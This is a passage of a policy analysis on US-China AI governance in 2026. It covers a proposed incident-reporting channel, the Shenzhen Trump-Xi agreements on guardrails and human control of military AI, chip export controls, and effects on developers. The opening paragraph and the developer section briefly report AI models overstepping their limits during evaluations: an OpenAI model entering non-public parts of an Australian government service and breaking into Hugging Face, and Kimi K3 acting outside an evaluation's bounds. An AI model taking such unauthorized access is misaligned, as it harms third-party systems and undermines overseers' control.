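A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. An early warning could have explained the intrusion before they retaliated. Chinese companies have had similar problems. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

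By 17 November, however, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after a warning. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a government has broken the agreement. The channel also depends on each side answering the other. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

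The channel is also for reporting accidents. It wouldn't reveal that one side was secretly developing AI faster than it had promised, so it couldn't replace the verification that a limit on development would need.

#### The November dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, the governments hadn't announced a date. There is no public sign that a separate round of the dialogue took place in November.

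Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their hour-long meeting also covered trade, energy and Iran (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, warning that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

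Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be at least minimum guardrails for superintelligence, but that they hadn't discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement, although Xi's remarks are compatible with both:

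| Subject | What American officials said | What Chinese accounts said |
|---|---|---|
| November dialogue | It would cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions | It would cover the risks and benefits of AI |
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed that there should be at least a minimum | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
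| Military AI | Neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

China's foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The public evidence for the two Shenzhen agreements therefore comes mainly from American officials, who had a reason to present the trip as a success. Bessent called the military agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

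Even if Beijing accepts Bessent's wording, the agreement may change little. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Neither government has much to gain from letting software start a war, so this promise is easy to make, as the Cold War hotline agreement was.

The words "major" and "involved" are also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list drawn up by AI is involved in the decision, but may have no time to question it. An outsider would struggle to find out afterwards how much the officer had decided. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was clearer because it named one decision. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

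### Chip controls and mutual suspicion

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few.

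Restrictions like these make it easier for Beijing to argue that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, the state-run Global Times said his essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" (quoted by ABC News). China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep the chip restrictions while asking China to cooperate. In November, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

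China objects to safety measures that would leave it permanently behind, but it doesn't treat safety itself as an American pretext. Xi raised safety in Washington and Shenzhen. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, spoke in September of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, and a government spokesperson said later that month that China was willing to continue the dialogue (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

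Trump's main argument against regulation is that it could let China overtake the United States. That is a reasonable worry about strict rules that bind only American companies, but it isn't a reason to reject a rule that binds both countries if each can check that the other is complying. In Shenzhen, he argued that global rules could stifle the technology. That objection would also apply to a rule binding both countries, but it is separate from the worry about China overtaking the United States.

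Chip controls and safety cooperation could support each other. A longer American lead would give American companies more time for precautions, and Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for Chinese commitments. There was no public sign of such an offer in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead three days after the new restrictions, so Beijing evidently didn't demand their removal as a condition for talking, though it might well demand it before accepting any limit on its own AI development.

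Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She said the leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. They did acknowledge this, which makes it easier for officials to meet and for researchers to compare methods, but it doesn't require any company to do anything differently.

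### Effects on developers so far

*Risk acceptance.* There is no clear public case of a frontier developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a model because of an international agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training after its model broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic put off its next training run on its own initiative. Anthropic also suspended two models because of export controls ordered by a single government. The Seoul thresholds could have stopped a project without anyone outside the company hearing about it, so the public record may understate their effect. But the leading companies all added their exceptions for when rivals are careless after Seoul, which suggests that the promise made there didn't remove the fear of being overtaken.

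Cooperation has done more for risk assessment. The Seoul deadline probably led several companies to publish frameworks sooner. The American and British institutes found flaws that developers then fixed, and the joint exercises showed how easily differences in method can distort results. These gains are modest, and nearly all come from the United States and its partners.

Cooperating on assessment is easier than cooperating on a long delay, because a company benefits from finding a fault in its model even if its rivals never look for theirs. A long delay is much more attractive if rivals delay too, so it depends on trust or enforcement, and none of these agreements provides either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China might start by exchanging limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. If they also agreed on checks before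 release, as Bessent wants, their cooperation could begin to affect how developers in both countries test models.

It is too soon to judge the 2026 agreements between the two countries. The governments announced the incident channel only ten weeks ago, and the Shenzhen meeting was about two weeks ago. The channel's first real test will come when a model from one country causes trouble in the other. How quickly the warning arrives and whether the other government believes it will help show how well the channel works.

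Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had pared back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. So far, the meeting is expected to deal mainly with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.
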